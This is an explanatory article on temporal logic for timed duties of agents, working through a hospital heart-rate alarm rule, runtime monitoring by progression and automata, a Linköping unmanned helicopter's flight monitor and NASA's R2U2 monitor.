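# Temporal logic rules for when an agent must act

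## How a temporal formula says when an agent must act

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements whose truth changes with time. Ordinary propositional logic can express that a patient's heart rate is high. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at every point so far", so it can also express that the rate has stayed high for a while, or that something must follow once it has. Engineers use temporal formulas as requirements for software, aircraft and robots because a program can check a formula against a record of what the system did.

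Duties with deadlines fit this scheme well. For example, a software agent on a hospital ward might be told to call for help within two minutes if a patient's heart rate has been high throughout the last ten. A nurse would understand this instruction at once, but a program needs further details, such as how many readings make up ten minutes, whether the duty starts again with each further high reading, and what to report while the two minutes are still running.

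Temporal logic in computing goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which adapted a tense logic, a philosophers' logic of past and future, to the verification of programs. Earlier methods mostly judged a program by the result it delivered when it halted. An operating system isn't supposed to halt, and Pnueli argued that its correctness consists largely in eventually responding to every request. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, handles the order of events but not the time between them. Pnueli deliberately left this out because he thought a real-time clock too powerful a tool for the purpose, and he treated the question of whether a response comes within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate domain. Ron Koymans addressed that question in 1990 with metric temporal logic (MTL), in which an operator can include a time interval.

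### Traces and operators

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's states or events, in time order. Its points are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each basic statement is either true or false at each point. In the ward example, *high* is true when the current heart-rate sample is above a limit the doctors have set, and *call* is true when the agent calls for help. Deciding which basic statements are true at which points is called labelling. The formula is evaluated using these labels, whether or not they are correct. If the sensor slips off the patient's finger and the software records a high rate, *high* still counts as true.

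A temporal formula is true or false of a trace at a particular point. In the table below, p and q stand for any formulas and t for the point in question.

| Written | Read | True at point t when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at t + 1 |
| F p | eventually | p is true at t or at some later point |
| G p | always | p is true at t and at every later point |
| p U q | until | q is true at t or at some later point, and p is true at every point from t up to, but not including, that one |
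| Y p | previously | t is not the first point, and p is true at t − 1 |
| O p | once | p is true at t or at some earlier point |
| H p | historically | p is true at t and at every earlier point |
| p S q | since | q is true at t or at some earlier point, and p is true at every point after that one, up to and including t |

The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for not, and, or, and if-then. The formula p → q is true wherever p is false. The truth conditions for the past operators follow those in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022). FRETish is a restricted form of English developed at NASA, and a tool called FRET translates it into temporal formulas.

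All the operators in the table except X and Y count the present point. Pnueli made the same choice for the future operators, but this is a convention, and other writers choose differently. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2019) defines both kinds of past operator. It uses the kind that includes the present for traces that advance in steps, and the kind that excludes it for continuous time. On the ward, if "historically" leaves out the present, then "high at every point in the last ten minutes" can be true when the current reading is low.

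Past operators make formulas easier to read. They add no expressive power to linear temporal logic, a result that *Once and For All* (Kupferman and Pnueli, 1995) describes as long known. Suppose the agent must never call before at least one high reading. With a past operator, this rule is G( call → O high ). With future operators alone, it is ¬( ¬high U (call ∧ ¬high) ), which means that the agent never calls if every reading so far, including the current one, has been below the limit. *More Past Glories* (Reynolds, 2000) continues a case for past operators that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck made in an earlier paper, "The Glory of the Past".

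Past operators also suit programs that check formulas. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), use the fact that each one depends only on the present point and the point before it. H p is true now exactly when p is true now and H p was true one step ago (or there was no step before). A program can therefore discard the rest of the history. The code they generate from a formula runs in time proportional to the length of the trace, and its memory use does not grow with the trace. Future operators need a different method, such as progression, in which the program rewrites the formula after each new state into what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

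### Adding time intervals

A bounded operator is limited to an interval [a,b], which picks out a stretch of time called the operator's window. At time t, the window runs from t + a to t + b for F[a,b] and G[a,b], and from t − b to t − a for O[a,b] and H[a,b], with both ends included. F[a,b] p and O[a,b] p are true at t when p is true at some point in the window. G[a,b] p and H[a,b] p are true at t when p is true at every point in the window.

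*Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) attaches an interval to the operators "until" and "since" and derives the other temporal operators from those two. In this scheme, an operator is bounded if its interval has a finite end, and LTL is the special case where every interval extends to infinity.

If the trace has one point per minute, the bounded operators shorten formulas but don't let them express anything new. For example, F[0,2] call is short for call ∨ X call ∨ X X call. A 24-hour window contains 1,441 points, so writing it out this way would take 1,441 clauses. Ulus observes that monitors that unfold intervals like this perform much worse as the bounds grow, so practical tools store the window in other ways.

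### The heart-rate rule, by hand

With one heart-rate sample a minute, the instruction to the ward agent becomes:

G( H[0,10] high → F[0,2] call )

The trigger comes before the arrow, and the required act and its deadline come after it. G applies the conditional at every point of the trace. Whenever the trigger is true, the agent has an obligation, which ends when the agent performs the act, when the deadline passes, or when some further condition releases the agent. *Bounded Response*, a specification library's entry for this common pattern, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user of a suspected malfunction within 11 time units.

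Suppose the rate is low at minutes 0, 1 and 2 and high from minute 3 onwards, and the agent does nothing.

| Minute | Sample | Samples in the ten-minute window | Trigger | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | 0 to 2 | false | none |
| 3 | high | 0 to 3 | false | none |
| 12 | high | 2 to 12 | false | none |
| 13 | high | 3 to 13 | true | call due by minute 15 |
| 14 | high | 4 to 14 | true | still open |
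| 15 | high | 5 to 15 | true | deadline reached without a call: breach |

The trigger first holds at minute 13. The interval [0,10] includes both of its ends, so it covers eleven samples, and the samples from minutes 3 to 13 are the first eleven in a row that are all high. At minute 12 there are only ten high samples, with nine minutes between the first and the last. A ward that wanted to require ten samples would write H[0,9], and the trigger would first hold at minute 12.

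A call at minute 13, 14 or 15 meets the obligation. A call at minute 12 does not, because F[0,2] at minute 13 covers nothing before minute 13. An agent that anticipated the problem and called a minute early would have to call again.

Suppose a loose contact makes one sample, at minute 9, come out low. Every window that contains minute 9 fails, and the first window without it runs from minute 10 to minute 20. The trigger moves from minute 13 to minute 20 and the deadline from 15 to 22, which delays help by seven minutes. The formula correctly expresses the word "throughout". If the doctors did not mean that, their original sentence was wrong, and they need a trigger that tolerates a stray reading.

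A normal reading *after* the trigger, however, does not cancel the obligation. If the rate returns to normal at minute 14, the obligation from minute 13 still requires the agent to call by minute 15, even though the patient has recovered. To release the agent in that case, the rule's author can weaken the required outcome to F[0,2] (call ∨ ¬high), which a normal reading also satisfies.

The rule places no limit on unnecessary calls, so an agent that called every three minutes would never breach it. The rule is also true of any trace in which no patient has a long enough run of high readings, whatever the agent does or would have done. A trace with no breaches may therefore mean only that the agent never had to call. Conrad and colleagues describe a requirement whose condition never arises as vacuously true.

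### When the history is shorter than the window

Suppose the patient's rate is already high at minute 0, when sampling starts. The window for H[0,10] reaches back to minute −10, but there are no samples before minute 0. Conrad and colleagues define "historically" to cover only the points that exist, so this one high sample makes H[0,10] high true, and a call is due by minute 2.

Perhaps that is prudent for a new arrival. It is not what "high throughout the last ten minutes" means to most people, and on a ward with frequent admissions, or a monitor that somebody restarts every morning, it would produce a steady supply of alarms based on one reading. The repair is to ask for the missing history explicitly. Write *true* for a statement that holds at every point. Then O[10,10] true holds exactly when there is a point ten steps back, and the trigger

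H[0,10] high ∧ O[10,10] true

first holds at minute 10, which makes the call due by minute 12. In the earlier example, with its three low samples at the start, the addition changes nothing.

### Samples and clocks

The timeline so far has treated each step of the trace as one minute, but steps and minutes no longer match once a sample goes missing. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) describes a tool that can measure an interval in either steps or clock time. In its discrete-time mode, messages have no timestamps and a message's time is its position in the sequence, so a bound of ten means ten messages. In its dense-time mode, every message carries a timestamp, and a bound of ten means ten units of clock time.

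The network might lose the samples for minutes 5 and 6 from the earlier patient, whose rate is high from minute 3. If the tool counts messages, the eleventh high one then arrives at minute 15, so the trigger holds two minutes late and the deadline falls two messages after that, at minute 17. If the tool uses timestamps, the window at minute 13 still reaches back to minute 3 and the trigger holds on time, but only on the assumption that the rate stayed high during the gap. Reelay keeps the last known value of a variable until a later message changes or clears it, so the high reading from minute 4 also stands for minutes 5 and 6.

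That assumption is reasonable for a door or a switch, which stays as it was until somebody moves it. It is less reasonable for a vital sign. If a sensor goes silent after a normal reading, the rule keeps treating the patient's reading as normal. Dips and peaks between two samples also go undetected unless something records them. Ulus similarly criticises an older tool, MonPoly, for evaluating formulas only at the sampling instants, which may cause it to miss a violation between them.

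### A trigger that stays true

In the worked example, the trigger holds at minute 13 and at every later minute while the rate stays high. Because G applies the conditional at each of these minutes, each one requires a call within two minutes. A call at minute 15 satisfies the requirement for minutes 13, 14 and 15, but the trigger at minute 16 requires another call by minute 18. The agent must therefore call at least once in every three minutes. If the rate stays high until minute 24 and drops at minute 25, the agent must make at least four calls, for example at minutes 15, 18, 21 and 24.

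If the author wanted one call per episode, the rule has to fire only when the trigger *becomes* true:

G( (H[0,10] high ∧ ¬Y H[0,10] high) → F[0,2] call )

The added part excludes every point at which the trigger was already true one step earlier, so the rule now fires at minute 13 but not at minute 14. One call by minute 15 is enough, even if the rate stays high for the next six hours. A new obligation arises only after a low sample and eleven more high ones. This version of the formula has no term for whether anyone came, which matters because repeated calls are a nuisance if a nurse has already answered but a safeguard if nobody has.

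*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of condition in FRETish, NASA's restricted English, and whoever writes a requirement must choose between them. After "upon", the response is due at the moment the condition turns from false to true. After "whenever", it is due at every point where the condition is true. The paper adds the second kind to FRET, which previously offered only the first. It treats "when", "where" and "if" as synonyms of "upon", so "when the rate is high" and "whenever the rate is high" yield different formulas, though few English speakers would hear so large a difference. The pattern library also mixes the two kinds. The general wording in *Bounded Response* is "whenever" the condition holds, but its example concerns the moment when the machine *starts* to assume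 a malfunction.

The first point of the trace is again a special case. Y p is false at point 0 for any formula p, because there is no earlier point. A condition that is true in the first sample therefore counts as having just become true, and in FRETish too it triggers the response. Havelund and Roşu have an operator for "starts to be true", but their generated code sets it to false at the first event. Suppose a patient arrives with a high rate that never comes down. Without the extra clause about history, H[0,10] high is true from minute 0 onward. The agent must then call by minute 2 under the FRETish convention, but never has to call under Havelund and Roşu's, because the trigger never changes from false to true. Adding O[10,10] true removes the difference, since the whole trigger is then false through minute 9 and becomes true at minute 10 under either convention.

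### What a finite trace can settle

Verification researchers sort properties of traces into safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps and can't be undone by later behaviour. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and however long the trace has run without it, some continuation would still satisfy the property. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) defines the contrast by whether an observer can detect a violation from a finite beginning of an infinite trace, which is always possible for a safety property and never for a liveness property.

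Without its deadline, the ward rule reads G( H[0,10] high → F call ). If the rate has been high for three days and the agent has not called, it still has not broken the rule, because it may call later, and this remains true however long it waits. An "eventually" without a bound is therefore a poor way to write a duty that anyone intends to check from a log. With the bound restored, the agent breaks the rule at minute 15, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

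Henzinger (1992) points out in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a promised response is a classic liveness property, but a response promised within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. He attributes this to the "liveliness" of time, meaning that time keeps passing and so the deadline is bound to arrive. A monitoring program may not register the deadline, however, if it measures time by counting samples. Such a program reaches minute 15 only when that minute's sample comes in. If the sensor fails at minute 14, the program keeps waiting and reports no breach, even once the obligation is overdue. A clock that runs independently of the sensor avoids this.

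Safety properties have a convenient common form. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that they are precisely the properties of the form "always P", where P depends only on the trace so far. The ward rule contains a future operator, but shifting the point of view by two minutes removes it:

G( O[2,2] H[0,10] high → O[0,2] call )

At each minute, if the trigger was true exactly two minutes ago, there must have been a call in that minute or since. On an endless trace this is the same rule, but a program can now immediately work out whether the inner part is true from what it has already received.

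Ulus goes further and leaves future operators out of online monitoring. Ulus argues that tracking all possible futures can take exponentially more resources, and that delaying the answer instead makes it too late for a control system. This is persuasive as engineering, but duties with deadlines involve a delay whichever operators are used. Nobody can tell at minute 13 whether the agent will call by minute 15, so the rewritten rule reports a breach only at minute 15. A warning at minute 14, while a call can still prevent the breach, requires a second formula for "triggered a minute ago and no call yet".

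A program that reads a trace as it grows needs a way to answer "not yet known". *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) provides one by giving a formula three possible values on an unfinished trace. The formula is true if it holds for every possible continuation of the trace, false if it holds for none, and inconclusive otherwise. The program reports these values as *satisfied*, *violated* and *undecided*.

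In the ward example, the single obligation that arises at minute 13 is undecided at first. It becomes satisfied as soon as the agent calls, or violated if the agent has not called by minute 15. The whole rule, with G in front, can become violated but never satisfied, because another run of high readings may always follow. Its verdict is still "undecided" even after the agent has called on time for ten years. The version without a deadline can never become satisfied or violated, because from any point some continuations satisfy it and others do not. Running the program on that version is therefore no use, since the verdict is always "undecided".

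The third verdict, "undecided", also matters when a log ends before the deadline. Suppose the recording stops at minute 14, with the trigger true at minute 13 and no call. Only "undecided" is justified, because the agent had a minute left. Someone who evaluates F[0,2] call only on the recorded points would find no call and declare a breach. Conrad and colleagues avoid this in FRETish by counting a response due "within" some number of steps as met if the trace, or the stretch in which the requirement applies, ends before the deadline. That is fairer to the agent, but it also counts an agent that never intended to call as compliant.

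A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports one of the three verdicts. Enforcement uses the monitor's verdict to stop, replace or demand an action, for instance by placing the call itself when the agent has not. Model checking examines every run of a model of the agent, before deployment, for a breach of the rule. A program is guaranteed to finish this check for some combinations of logic and time but not for others. Model checking covers more runs than monitoring, but it requires a model of the agent. Havelund and Roşu wrote that they turned to monitoring because proof techniques of this kind usually do not scale to systems of real size unless someone first simplifies the system, more or less by hand.

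## An unmanned helicopter that checks its own flight against timed rules

A research group at Linköping University in Sweden put a monitor for timed rules on board an unmanned helicopter. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) described it briefly in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, and Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009) described it at greater length in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*. The aircraft was a modified Yamaha RMAX, 3.6 metres long, with a maximum take-off weight of 95 kg. It carried three small computers: one for flight control, one for images and one, with a 1.4 GHz processor, for planning and monitoring.

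The group was working towards a rescue mission modelled on the aftermath of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In the first half, helicopters search an area for injured people, and in the second, they deliver boxes of food and medicine to them. The group flew the first half at a training centre for rescue workers in southern Sweden. Two helicopters divided an area of 290 by 185 metres between them and in ten minutes found all eleven bodies placed there, which were a mix of people and dummies close to body temperature. They also reported three bodies that were not there. These flights mainly tested the image processing. Timed rules matter more in the second half, where a helicopter can drop a box or fail to lift one. The group had to simulate that half because the winch and electromagnet for picking up boxes were not ready.

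### One logic for the plan and the flight

Temporal Action Logic (TAL) is a logic for reasoning about actions and the changes they cause. It represents the world as features whose values vary over time, such as a helicopter's altitude or whether a box is attached to it. The group's planning program, TALplanner, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and discards any sequence whose predicted states break a rule. For example, one rule permits moving a box only if it is too far from its destination or in the way of something else.

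The planner's predictions assume that every action works, so during the flight a monitor checks formulas of the same logic against what actually happens. The designers choose which conditions matter, because an alarm at any difference between the predicted and measured states would go off even when a helicopter that should be at 5 metres measures 4.984. They don't have to write every formula themselves, since the shared logic lets the software derive some from the plan. If the plan has a helicopter pick up a box and put it down later, the software can add a formula requiring the box to stay attached in between.

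A formula can also belong to a single action and start when the action starts. The one for picking up a box, with times in milliseconds, is

F[0,5000] G[0,1000] attached(uav, box)

The box must stay attached to the magnet for at least one second, starting within five seconds. Without the inner G, a momentary attachment would count as a success.

Some rules need to refer to what the helicopter is doing as well as to the state of the world. Doherty and colleagues want a rule that a box stays attached until the helicopter puts it down. They first define this by altitude, so that once the helicopter is above 7 metres with a box, the box must stay attached until the helicopter is below 4 metres. That rule never triggers if the box falls off at 5 metres on the way up. They solve this with execution flags, which are basic statements that are true while a named action is running. The rule can then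 require the box to stay attached until the put-down action begins.

The monitor gets its states from DyKnow, the group's software for collecting and combining sensor data. Readings from different parts of the system arrive at different times, so DyKnow estimates the state at a given moment from the readings it has received so far. Requesting the state from a moment ago gives more readings time to arrive, but delays every verdict by the same amount.

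When a formula fails, the helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. It then runs a recovery routine, if the designers attached one to that formula. After a failed take-off with a loaded carrier, for instance, the routine can lower the planner's estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift. TALplanner then makes a new plan from the current state. After repeated failures, a routine may drop some goals or contact a human. Replanning after a dropped box requires knowing where the box ended up. The simulator supplied the box's position, but the group had not yet tested how a real helicopter would find it.

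### The rule on engine power

Both papers give a rule for an aircraft whose power use may exceed its continuous maximum M for a short time. It may go above M, but not as far as f times M, for up to τ units of time, if power then stays at or below M for at least τ′:

G ∀uav ( power(uav) > M → ( power(uav) < f·M U[0,τ] G[0,τ′] power(uav) ≤ M ) )

The opening G ∀uav applies the rule at every moment to every aircraft, and any reading above M is a trigger. The inner G[0,τ′] is true at a moment if power stays at or below M for the next τ′, so it marks the start of a full rest period. U[0,τ] requires a rest period to start within τ of the trigger and power to stay below f·M until then. Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström repeat the rule in *Robotics, Temporal Logic and Stream Reasoning* and point out that it only detects when the control software has failed to make the aircraft behave this way.

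A plain threshold alarm compares the current reading with a fixed number. If that number is M, the alarm goes off during every permitted burst. If it is f·M, the engine can run slightly above M indefinitely without an alarm. No number in between works, because whether a reading is acceptable depends on what came before and what follows. A programmer could get the right behaviour from a cap and two timers, but would have to write and check new code for every such rule.

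A similar formula deals with noisy sensors. One bad reading breaks a rule that speed must never exceed T, much as one bad sample delayed the call for help in the heart-rate rule. Doherty and colleagues first relax the rule to G F[0,τ] speed ≤ T. This tolerates bad readings, but a single reading at or below T in every stretch of length τ satisfies it, so a helicopter could fly too fast nearly all the time. Kvarnström and colleagues give the stricter version as G( speed > T → F[0,τ] G[0,τ′] speed ≤ T ), which has the form of the power rule without the cap.

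### Progression, one state at a time

The monitor checks all these formulas by progression, a method Bacchus and Kabanza developed for planning. Later monitors for legal duties and customer-service agents also use it. After each new state, the monitor replaces each formula with a residual formula, which is true of the rest of the trace exactly when the original is true of the whole trace. The monitor therefore never has to look at an old state again.

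In the table, A and B are any formulas, and A⁺ is the residual of A after the new state.

| Formula | Residual after the new state |
|---|---|
| basic statement p | *true* if p is true in the new state, otherwise *false* |
| ¬A | ¬A⁺ |
| A ∧ B | A⁺ ∧ B⁺ |
| A ∨ B | A⁺ ∨ B⁺ |
| G A | A⁺ ∧ G A |
| F A | A⁺ ∨ F A |
| A U B | B⁺ ∨ ( A⁺ ∧ (A U B) ) |

The last three rules split a formula into a part about the present and a copy of itself for the future. "Always A" means A is true now and "always A" is true in the next state. "A until B" means either B is true now, or A is true now and "A until B" is true in the next state. After each step, the program simplifies the result. For example, *true* ∨ A becomes *true*, and *false* ∨ A becomes A.

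A bounded operator follows the same pattern, except that its interval moves one time unit closer with each state, assuming one state per time unit.

| Formula | Residual if the window has opened (a = 0) | Residual if it has not (a > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| F[a,b] A | A⁺ ∨ F[0,b−1] A | F[a−1,b−1] A |
| G[a,b] A | A⁺ ∧ G[0,b−1] A | G[a−1,b−1] A |
| A U[a,b] B | B⁺ ∨ ( A⁺ ∧ (A U[0,b−1] B) ) | A⁺ ∧ (A U[a−1,b−1] B) |

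The window ends when b falls below zero. An F or U that is still undecided then becomes *false*, and a G that has not failed becomes *true*. The helicopter's times are in milliseconds and its states are 100 ms apart, so each step normally subtracts 100 from b instead of 1.

For example, suppose M is 12 kW, there is one reading per second, and power is *normal* when it is at most 12 kW. In flight 1, power must return to normal within four seconds, while in flight 2, it must stay normal for four seconds.

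| Second | Flight 1: power | Residual of F[0,4] normal | Flight 2: power | Residual of G[0,4] normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | F[0,3] normal | 11 | G[0,3] normal |
| 1 | 14 | F[0,2] normal | 10 | G[0,2] normal |
| 2 | 13 | F[0,1] normal | 12 | G[0,1] normal |
| 3 | 13 | F[0,0] normal | 11 | G[0,0] normal |
| 4 | 13 | *false* | 11 | *true* |

Both verdicts come at the last possible moment. A bounded "eventually" can become *true* early, as it would have in flight 1 with a reading of 12, but it can become *false* only at its deadline. A bounded "always" can be confirmed only at its deadline, though a single violation makes it *false* at once, as a reading of 13 would have done in flight 2.

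For the power rule, let f·M be 15 kW and let τ and τ′ both be two seconds. Write *capped* for a power below 15. A reading of 14 at second 0 triggers the rule. No rest period has started and power is under the cap, so the residual for this trigger is

capped U[0,1] G[0,2] normal

At second 1, power drops to 11. The rest period may have started now or may still start at second 2, and the residual allows for both:

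G[0,1] normal ∨ ( capped U[0,0] G[0,2] normal )

At second 2, power is back at 14. The first alternative fails because the rest was too short, and the second alternative fails because a rest had to start by now. The residual is *false*, so the monitor reports a violation, although the same reading of 14 was acceptable at second 0. If power had stayed at 11 through second 3, the first alternative would have become *true*.

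### Cost and flight tests

The group timed progression on the helicopter's own computer, using artificial traces that included the worst cases. The first test formula was G F[0,1000] p, meaning that p is never false for more than a second. Each step took about 30 microseconds when p was always true and up to about 47 otherwise. The second formula had the form of the stricter speed rule and took between 32 and 72 microseconds per step. With a new state every 100 ms, the computer could keep up with about 2,500 copies of the first formula or 1,500 of the second, even in the worst case. Using only five per cent of its processing time, it could handle 125 copies of the first or 75 of the second. The rescue missions needed a few dozen formulas at most, so the group expected any bottleneck to come from collecting and processing the sensor data rather than from progression.

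A one-hour time limit is no harder to check than a one-second limit. Suppose p is false in two states in a row. The residual of the first test formula then contains both F[0,900] p and F[0,800] p. Anything that meets the second deadline also meets the first, so the program keeps only F[0,800] p. The program never has to store more than one deadline, however long the window is.

There is less evidence on how well the monitor catches failures. On the real helicopter, the group tested only formulas about flight itself, and the aircraft was so stable that there was little to detect. The group ran the tests with boxes in the simulator, where it injected faults such as dropped boxes and failed take-offs. Some unplanned failures also occurred there, because the simulated physics let a box released in mid-air bounce and roll away. Kvarnström and colleagues report that the monitor detected a variety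 of failures, but neither paper reports how many it missed or how many false alarms it raised.

### Growing residuals and late verdicts

The program can merge deadlines because the leftover parts of these formulas are so similar, but other formulas can grow. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) note in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* that a single step can double a formula's length, so in the worst case its length grows exponentially with the trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) write in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that simplifying after every step usually prevents this, but some formulas still grow exponentially.

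The main alternative is an automaton, a fixed diagram of nodes connected by arrows, which a program builds from the formula in advance. During monitoring, each new state of the trace determines which arrow to follow, and the program only has to remember the current node. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) compared the two methods on a richer logic and found that the progressed formula could grow along the trace, while the automata-based monitor stayed about the same size. However, the automaton may be very large from the start. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, put its worst-case size at exponential in the length of the formula, though the time per step doesn't depend on the length of the trace.

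Progression can also return its result late. The Linköping algorithm as printed has a small delay because it checks whether an interval has expired only at the start of the next step. In flight 1, it would return an expired F at second 4 and *false* at second 5. The program can avoid this by replacing expired intervals when it simplifies the formula.

Other delays are harder to remove. Amjad and colleagues give the example X a ∨ X ¬a, which is true of every trace, since a will be either true or false in the next state. A program that simplifies only by local rules can't reduce this formula to true until the next state arrives. Contradictions cause the same problem, with worse consequences. Suppose one part of a formula requires the helicopter to land within 60 seconds and another requires it to stay above 50 metres for the next 90 seconds. The helicopter must break one of them, but each part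 can still be satisfied on its own, so the program may report nothing for a full minute.

Simple rewriting doesn't always reach a verdict. Winkler and colleagues consider a rule that a number x must rise at every step and must at some point equal 2. If x is 0 and then 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied. But the residual is still that x must keep rising and must at some point equal 2, and rewriting never turns this into *false* as long as x keeps rising.

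The remedy is a satisfiability check, which determines whether any continuation of the trace could make the residual true. Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that progression reaches every verdict as early as possible if the program recognises all residuals that are always true or always false. They add that a complete test can take a lot of computation, so a practical monitor has to balance early verdicts against speed.

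### Progression compared with automata

In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues measured this trade-off. They used a version of LTL for finite traces, in which a formula is always either true or false of the trace so far. Their monitors also determine whether that value can still change. At each state, the progression monitor rewrites the formula once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first rewrite gives the current value, and a satisfiability check on the second shows whether that value is final. The automata monitor gets both results from its current node.

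Each method had 180 seconds per case. On formulas without arithmetic, progression finished 18% more cases than automata, and running both in parallel finished about 30% more. On 3,637 cases from business-process logs, automata finished 2,621, progression 3,535 and the combination 3,577. Automata were about twice as fast on cases that both methods finished, but they often ran out of time before the automaton was complete. The gap was wider for formulas with arithmetic, such as the one about x, where progression finished 32 of 36 cases and automata 19.

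In every case without arithmetic where progression ran out of time and automata did not, the correct final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this is because proving that no suitable continuation exists is harder for their satisfiability checker than finding one. A monitor needs the satisfiability check to identify permanent violations.

These results do not show which method would suit the helicopter better, because the logic in the comparison has no bounded operators and the tests ran on a much faster computer with far more time than 100 ms per state. The Linköping monitor has no satisfiability check, but the power rule doesn't need one. The rule only requires low power, so a residual that still has time left can always be satisfied if power drops at once and stays low. A check would become useful if the monitor had to combine rules that can conflict, such as the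 ones on landing and altitude.

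## NASA's R2U2: checking a recent time window in fixed memory

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitor for aircraft, spacecraft and robots that have little computing power to spare. Its algorithms were designed for NASA, and a group at Iowa State University develops it. Aurandt (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, lists deployments on the humanoid robot Robonaut2, on two unmanned aircraft, on a sounding rocket and in the vehicle manager of NASA's Lunar Gateway, a space station designed to orbit the Moon.

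R2U2 fixes its memory use in advance, which matters on hardware that nobody can upgrade after launch. One Japanese satellite mission required a provable limit of 200 KB. The Linköping helicopter's monitor, by contrast, rewrites its formulas during flight, and some formulas can grow.

### Mission-time LTL

R2U2's rules are written in mission-time LTL. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, by Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, defines this logic and a past-time counterpart. Every temporal operator has a finite interval of whole time steps, including both ends. The logic has no "next" operator because G[1,1] p means the same thing. It also has no unbounded "always", but a rule doesn't need a G in front because R2U2 evaluates each formula at every time step and outputs a stream of verdicts.

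The future and past versions are separate languages, and the heart-rate rule mixes them. To fit it into the future version, its author can date each obligation from the start of the ten minutes instead of the end:

G[0,10] high → F[10,12] call

At step t, this formula requires a call between t + 10 and t + 12 if the rate is high from t to t + 10. The obligation from minute 13 in the original example is now assigned to minute 3, but the call is still due by minute 15. This version also avoids false alarms from a short history, because every window starts at an existing reading.

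"Until" and "since" have slightly different meanings in mission-time LTL and MTL. For example, *quiet* S[5,10] *reset* requires a reset between five and ten steps ago. In MTL, the machine must also have been quiet from just after the reset up to now, but in mission-time LTL, only up to five steps ago, where the window ends. R2U2 used the MTL meaning for past operators until Aurandt and colleagues rewrote them, so the same "since" formula can get a different verdict in the new version.

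### A counter, a timestamp and a deadline

With regular samples, a counter can check H[0,10] high without storing the last eleven readings and looking through them at every step. The counter goes up by one at each high reading, stops at 11 and returns to zero at a low reading. The trigger holds whenever the counter is at 11. If the counter starts at zero, the trigger can't hold until there have been eleven readings. An author who wants the literal meaning of H, which ignores missing earlier readings, can start the counter at 11.

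When samples arrive irregularly, the program stores the time of the last low reading instead. The trigger holds when more than ten minutes have passed since that reading. To require a full history, the program also stores the time of the first reading.

If the tool keeps each value until the next message, the program has to store when the low stretch ends. In the ward example, the last low reading is at minute 2. If the network loses the readings from minutes 3 and 4, the tool keeps the low value until minute 5, and the trigger moves from minute 13 to minute 15.

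A small change lets the trigger allow for one stray low reading. The program stores the times of the last two low readings, and the trigger holds when the older one is more than ten minutes old. Some conditions need more memory. An exact average over the last ten minutes requires storing every reading from that window, because the program has to subtract each one as it leaves the window.

Some windows end before the present. For example, H[5,15] high is true if the rate was high throughout the period from fifteen to five minutes ago. The program can run the ordinary ten-minute check and delay each answer by five minutes, which means storing five answers at one reading a minute. With many readings a second, storing only the times at which the answer changes takes less memory. Each low reading keeps the answer false for more than ten minutes, so the answer can change at most twice in any five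 minutes, and two timestamps are enough.

To check the deadline, the program stores only the time of the oldest trigger not yet followed by a call, much as the helicopter's monitor keeps only the earliest deadline. A call clears the stored time.

In the table below, the rate is low until minute 2 and high from minute 3, and the agent calls only once, at minute 15.

| Minute | Counter | Minutes since last low reading | Call | Oldest unanswered trigger | Report |
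|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no | none | undecided |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | no | none | undecided |
| 13 | 11 | 11 | no | 13 | undecided |
| 14 | 11 | 12 | no | 13 | undecided |
| 15 | 11 | 13 | yes | none | undecided |
| 16 | 11 | 14 | no | 16 | undecided |
| 17 | 11 | 15 | no | 16 | undecided |
| 18 | 11 | 16 | no | 16 | violated |

A program needs only one of the two middle columns, so it can find the first breach with two small numbers. To list every breach, it would also have to store which of the last two minutes had triggers, because the register keeps only the oldest one.

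The saving is trivial for eleven readings but not for a day of readings taken every second.

| | Ten minutes, one reading a minute | 24 hours, one reading a second |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in the window | 11 | 86,401 |
| Memory to store them at one bit each | 11 bits | 10.8 KB |
| Memory for the counter | 4 bits | 17 bits |
| Readings to examine per step, with a full search | 11 | 86,401 |
| Readings to examine per step, with the counter | 1 | 1 |

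A program that stores the whole window can avoid the full search by keeping a running count of low readings, but it still needs the 10.8 KB.

### How R2U2 stores its results

R2U2's compiler splits a rule's formula into parts and turns each part into instructions, which the monitor reads when it runs. Engineers can therefore load new rules without recompiling the monitor.

Each part of a formula has a queue for its results. Each entry is a verdict and a time step, and R2U2 merges consecutive entries with the same verdict. If a queue contains (true, 3) followed by (false, 7), the part was false at every step from 4 to 7. If it is also false at step 8, (false, 8) replaces (false, 7).

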